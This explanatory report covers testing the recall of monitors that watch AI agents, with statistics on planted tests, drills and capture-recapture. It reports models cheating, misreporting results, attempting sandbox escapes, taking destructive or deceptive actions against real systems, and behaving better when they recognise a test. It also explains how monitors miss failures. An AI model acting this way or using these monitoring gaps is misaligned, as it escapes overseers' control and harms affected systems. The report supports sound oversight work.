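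Reports under both systems could at least reveal slow detection. The EU code requires an incident's start date, and California's reporting system collects the incident's date. If a company reports within 15 days of discovery, the gap between the incident and the report gives the detection delay to within about two weeks. California's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. The summary must contain anonymised, aggregated information, but the law does not specifically require it to include how long the incidents went unnoticed.

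## Testing how much a monitor misses

A reporting duty covers only failures that somebody has found, and a monitor that raises no alerts may have missed some. Suppose an agent causes three serious failures a month on average, at unrelated times. A monitor that catches 80% of them will raise no alerts in about 9% of months (e^−2.4), and one that catches 10% will raise none in about 74% (e^−0.3). A month without alerts is therefore reassuring only if the operator already knows that the monitor catches a large share of failures. To measure that share, called recall, the operator needs failures it knows about by some other means.

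### Four ways to find out

| Method | What the operator does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Adds invented failures to the transcripts the monitor reads | The share of such cases the monitor flags | Whether real failures look like them |
| Replay of past incidents | Runs the current monitor on transcripts of real failures | Whether it would catch those failures now | Whether it would catch different ones |
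| Independent second search | Searches the same records by another method | Which real failures the monitor missed | Failures that both methods miss |
| Timed drill | Starts a harmless imitation of a failure without warning the staff on duty | How long people take to notice and stop it | How they would handle an unfamiliar failure |

Planted cases are the easiest to produce in large numbers. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic both use them. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person.

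The gap between those two figures can be large. If the first stage flags 95% of failures, the second stage keeps 90% of those and reviewers recognise 70% of what they read, the company notices about 60% of failures, though it could truthfully report a recall of 95%. To measure the lower figure, it has to leave the planted cases in the queue until a reviewer has dealt with them. But people find targets more easily when targets are common, so a company that plants many cases only during a test will overestimate how well its reviewers usually do.

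Planted cases can also be too easy to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector for AI agents running on company computers without permission. The detector scanned for the planted agents seconds after they started, and all but one showed both of their identifying signals the whole time. The paper acknowledges that this measures the best case, because real agents come and go.

Real failures are more convincing test cases, but somebody has to find them first. When UK AISI measured how often models cheat in its evaluations, it checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

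Replays have a similar bias, and developers often improve a monitor after reading the transcripts they later replay. A replay is therefore better for finding a monitor's weaknesses than for showing that it works well. Anthropic's replay was useful mainly because one monitor failed it by accepting Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

Planted transcripts and replays don't test whether the operator's systems record failures correctly; they assume it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that recent incidents were easier to notice because the agents left so much evidence, and that developers should protect their recording systems in case future agents tamper with them. A drill can also test the recording if a live agent carries it out in a sealed environment.

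The shop could run a drill in which a test customer asks a copy of the agent for a refund on a 70-day-old order. The copy has been instructed to grant it. Someone outside the monitoring team notes the start time, and the shop records when the monitor raises a flag, when someone opens it, and when a person responsible recognises the failure. The shop can then measure each part of the detection delay without waiting for a real failure.

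### What a clean result proves

As with false alarms, a clean result on n planted failures sets a limit on the miss rate. If the monitor misses a share p of such failures and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

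p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor misses none of n independent, representative failures, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Catching all the failures in a set of 300 therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%, at that confidence level. A company with ten serious failures a day could have a monitor that passes this test and still misses about one failure every ten days.

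One miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two misses raise it to about 2.1%. With very few tests, the approximation is inaccurate and the operator should solve the original equation. A monitor that catches three incidents out of three could miss up to 63% of similar ones. The same reasoning applies to drills. If staff stop the agent within an hour in all of ten drills, up to 26% of similar failures could take longer.

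Test cases are often less independent than they look. An operator might make 300 cases by writing ten scenarios and producing 30 versions of each. If the monitor treats all versions of a scenario alike, the operator has run only ten independent tests, and the limit is 26% rather than 1%. An operator can also spoil a test by correcting the monitor after each miss and running the same cases again. A clean result then shows only that the operator has fixed those cases, and measuring recall requires new ones.

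The result also depends on what counts as a detection. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, prefers monitors that score severity, because users can then choose their own threshold, such as 7. Suppose all 300 planted cases score at least 5, but 60 score below 7. An operator that counts any score of 5 or more as a detection can report no misses. But if its alarm sounds only at 7 or above, the monitor has missed 20% of the cases.

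### Whether the tests resemble real failures

The rule of three does not account for how the operator made the tests. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, November 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers produced the test cases. Faisal (2026) gives the 0.2% figure in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*.

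An operator that tested 300 cases from the easiest end of that range would have about a 55% chance of seeing no misses (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). It would then report a miss rate below 1%, while missing 23% of failures like the hardest cases. Testing more easy cases would make the operator more confident without correcting the mistake.

The miss rate in real use depends on the mix of failures. If 90% of them resemble the easiest cases and 10% the hardest, the monitor misses about 2.5%. With an even split, it misses nearly 12%. Nobody knows the true mix for serious failures, because operators have found so few of them.

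GovAI recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, because the measured rates are otherwise uninformative. This advice is good but hard to follow for failures that have never happened. An operator can at least report the miss rate for each kind of test case. An average miss rate would hide the worst result and would fall if the operator added more easy cases.

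A blind comparison can also reveal unrealistic tests. The shop could mix its planted late refunds with real ones and ask staff to tell them apart. Staff might notice that the planted conversations state the order's age plainly, while in the real ones the agent mentions only a gesture of goodwill. In that case, the monitor may be catching the planted refunds by a clue that the real ones lack. If staff can't tell the two apart, that is some evidence that the tests are realistic, but a language model may still notice differences that people don't.

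### Estimating how many failures remain

A second search can find failures that the first missed, and if the two searches are independent, the overlap between them also gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

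Let n₁ be the number of failures the first search finds, n₂ the number the second finds, and m the number both find. The second search has found a share m/n₁ of the failures already known. If it finds the same share of all N failures, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose the shop's monitor finds 80 late refunds in a week. The finance team checks delivery dates without seeing the monitor's flags and finds 50, 40 of which the monitor also found. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. The two searches found 90 different refunds, so about ten remain undetected.

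Anthropic's July search found three incidents. A much larger search later found four, including the same three. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that no incidents remain to be found. This estimate is nearly worthless for two reasons.

Four incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate. Whenever the second search finds everything the first one did, the estimated total equals the number the second search found. The usual formula for the margin of error then gives zero, which is absurd with so few incidents. A second search that misses up to 63% of incidents could still find the same three again, and if it missed that many, its four finds would imply a total of about 11.

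The searches were also not independent. Both used AI to look for signs of internet access, so incidents that were easy for one to find were likely to be easy for the other. Suppose there were 20 incidents, four with obvious signs of internet access and 16 with none. If both searches found only the obvious four, the estimate would be about four instead of 20.

METR may provide a more independent search. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic staff to share confidential information with it. The overlap between searches would be more informative if METR chose its own signs to look for and included failures that don't involve the internet. Even then, a handful of incidents would be too few for a precise estimate of the total.

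### Why Anthropic's audits gave no warning

Developers also test models before release, partly to learn what their monitors will need to catch. Anthropic says its audits did not show that its models had problems as severe as those the incidents revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope.

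Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models, but reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The pre-release audit therefore found this tendency but did not establish how far the model would take it.

The audit was also too imprecise to settle an important choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one of them on early forms of tasks meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded for accepting that it could not succeed. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

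Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. At the time, the test results were consistent with either a real difference or none. An operator should ask how large a difference a test could have detected before treating "no significant change" as good news.

### What the later simulations measured

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations in which an automated auditor creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also simulated tasks that required escaping a sandbox, and a simplified version of the attack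 on Hugging Face.

| Share of simulated runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to escape the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer that had run only the third test would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5, even though the model had already attacked real systems. The same scenario did lead a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks to attack in 38% of runs.

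The rates in the hacking exercise may be higher than in ordinary use. The auditor adapts its approach to elicit harmful actions, which a fixed environment would not do. The scenario also combines conditions that may be rare, such as an impossible task and unclear permission, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise. If they arose in one task in 100,000 and Mythos 5.1 behaved as it did in the simulation, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 33 severely harmful runs a day. If they arose in one task in 10 million, there would be about one every three days.

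The results are also hard to interpret because the models were right to think the exercise was fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. No model stated that both the infrastructure and the people were real and then caused severe harm. A model that behaves badly in a recognisable simulation might therefore behave well in a real system. The results are still a concern because Mythos 5 also called real systems simulated during its attack through PyPI.

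The simulation isn't a dependable way to rank models either. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of simulated runs, a lower rate than the newer Mythos 5.1, even though it had attacked a real company in four earlier runs. Anthropic is unsure of the exact order because the results depend on how the auditor works.

The simulations are more useful for finding behaviour to investigate than for predicting how often it will occur. Anthropic has made the three scenarios a standard part of its testing before release. A developer can also use the simulation transcripts as planted cases to test its monitors, although they will share the simulations' unrealistic features.

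### When models recognise a test

UK AISI uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the operator will underestimate how often the model misbehaves in use and will have fewer realistic failures to test the monitor on.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports an example. The experiment gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An obvious test could therefore make Fable 5.2 look about five times as honest as a less obvious one. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used only one of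 the benchmark's tasks.

The same experiment shows that people can mislabel test cases. peralice first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked acceptable. A closer look showed that the code used slightly different numbers from those the model had reported, and that the difference mattered. Anyone measuring a monitor's recall against labels from a quick reading could count correct flags like this one as false alarms.

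Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models hiding bad behaviour would be expected to do better there.

Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their results. Telling them what it tested substantially improved their results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured.

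*scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that in tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its operator did not intend, models acted about the same whether they believed they were in an evaluation or in real use. The paper warns against relying on a single number, because cheap automated measures make errors that a person can find only by reading the runs.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some American models, can tell when someone is evaluating them. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates more realistic deployments, which should make tests harder to recognize. But OpenAI's results suggest that a lack of realism is not the only problem, because a model can also guess the wrong purpose.

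An operator therefore has to compare how the same model handles similar decisions in tests and in real work, as OpenAI has started to do. It can't correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour is always worse, or always better.

### What an assessor should ask for

Someone judging a monitoring system from outside needs four kinds of evidence:

| Ask for | An answer that says little | A more useful answer |
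|---|---|---|
| Recall at the operating threshold | "The monitor scored 0.98 in testing" | The share of planted failures that staff recognised, with the alarm set as it is in daily use |
| Coverage | "We monitor our coding agents" | The share of activity checked in each setting, including tests, outside partners' systems and subagents |
| Measured delay | "We review flags promptly" | The typical and longest times from failure to flag, review, recognition and shutdown, in drills and real cases |
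| Evidence from real cases | "We know of no serious incidents" | Every known failure, when it began and what first drew attention to it |

Most of this information is not public. GovAI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of their offline monitoring. It asks the companies to report coverage, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

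To judge a recall figure, the assessor should ask how many tests the operator ran, how many scenarios the tests came from, and whether anyone had used them to improve the monitor. The figure should be for the model now in use, because Taylor and colleagues measured a decline in monitorability that could make an older figure too high.

A coverage figure should specify whether it counts automated checking or human review, because the amounts differ enormously. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of AI agent activity or less, although automated monitors check far more. An assessor should also multiply coverage by recall, the share of failures detected in the activity checked. A monitor that checks 70% of activity and detects 60% of the failures in it detects 42% of all failures, if failures are equally common in the unchecked activity.

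An operator's own tests are weaker evidence than tests by someone with no stake in the result. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, including that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and can be trusted. The evaluators could then choose their own test cases and see results that the developer can't publish.

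A monitor's record on real failures is the evidence that is hardest to inflate by choosing favorable tests. The share of known failures that the monitor flagged first roughly estimates its recall outside tests. In at least four of the five 2026 incidents described earlier, something other than routine transcript monitoring led to the discovery. Public cases may over-represent slow discoveries, but an assessor with access to a company's internal incident list can also count the quick ones.
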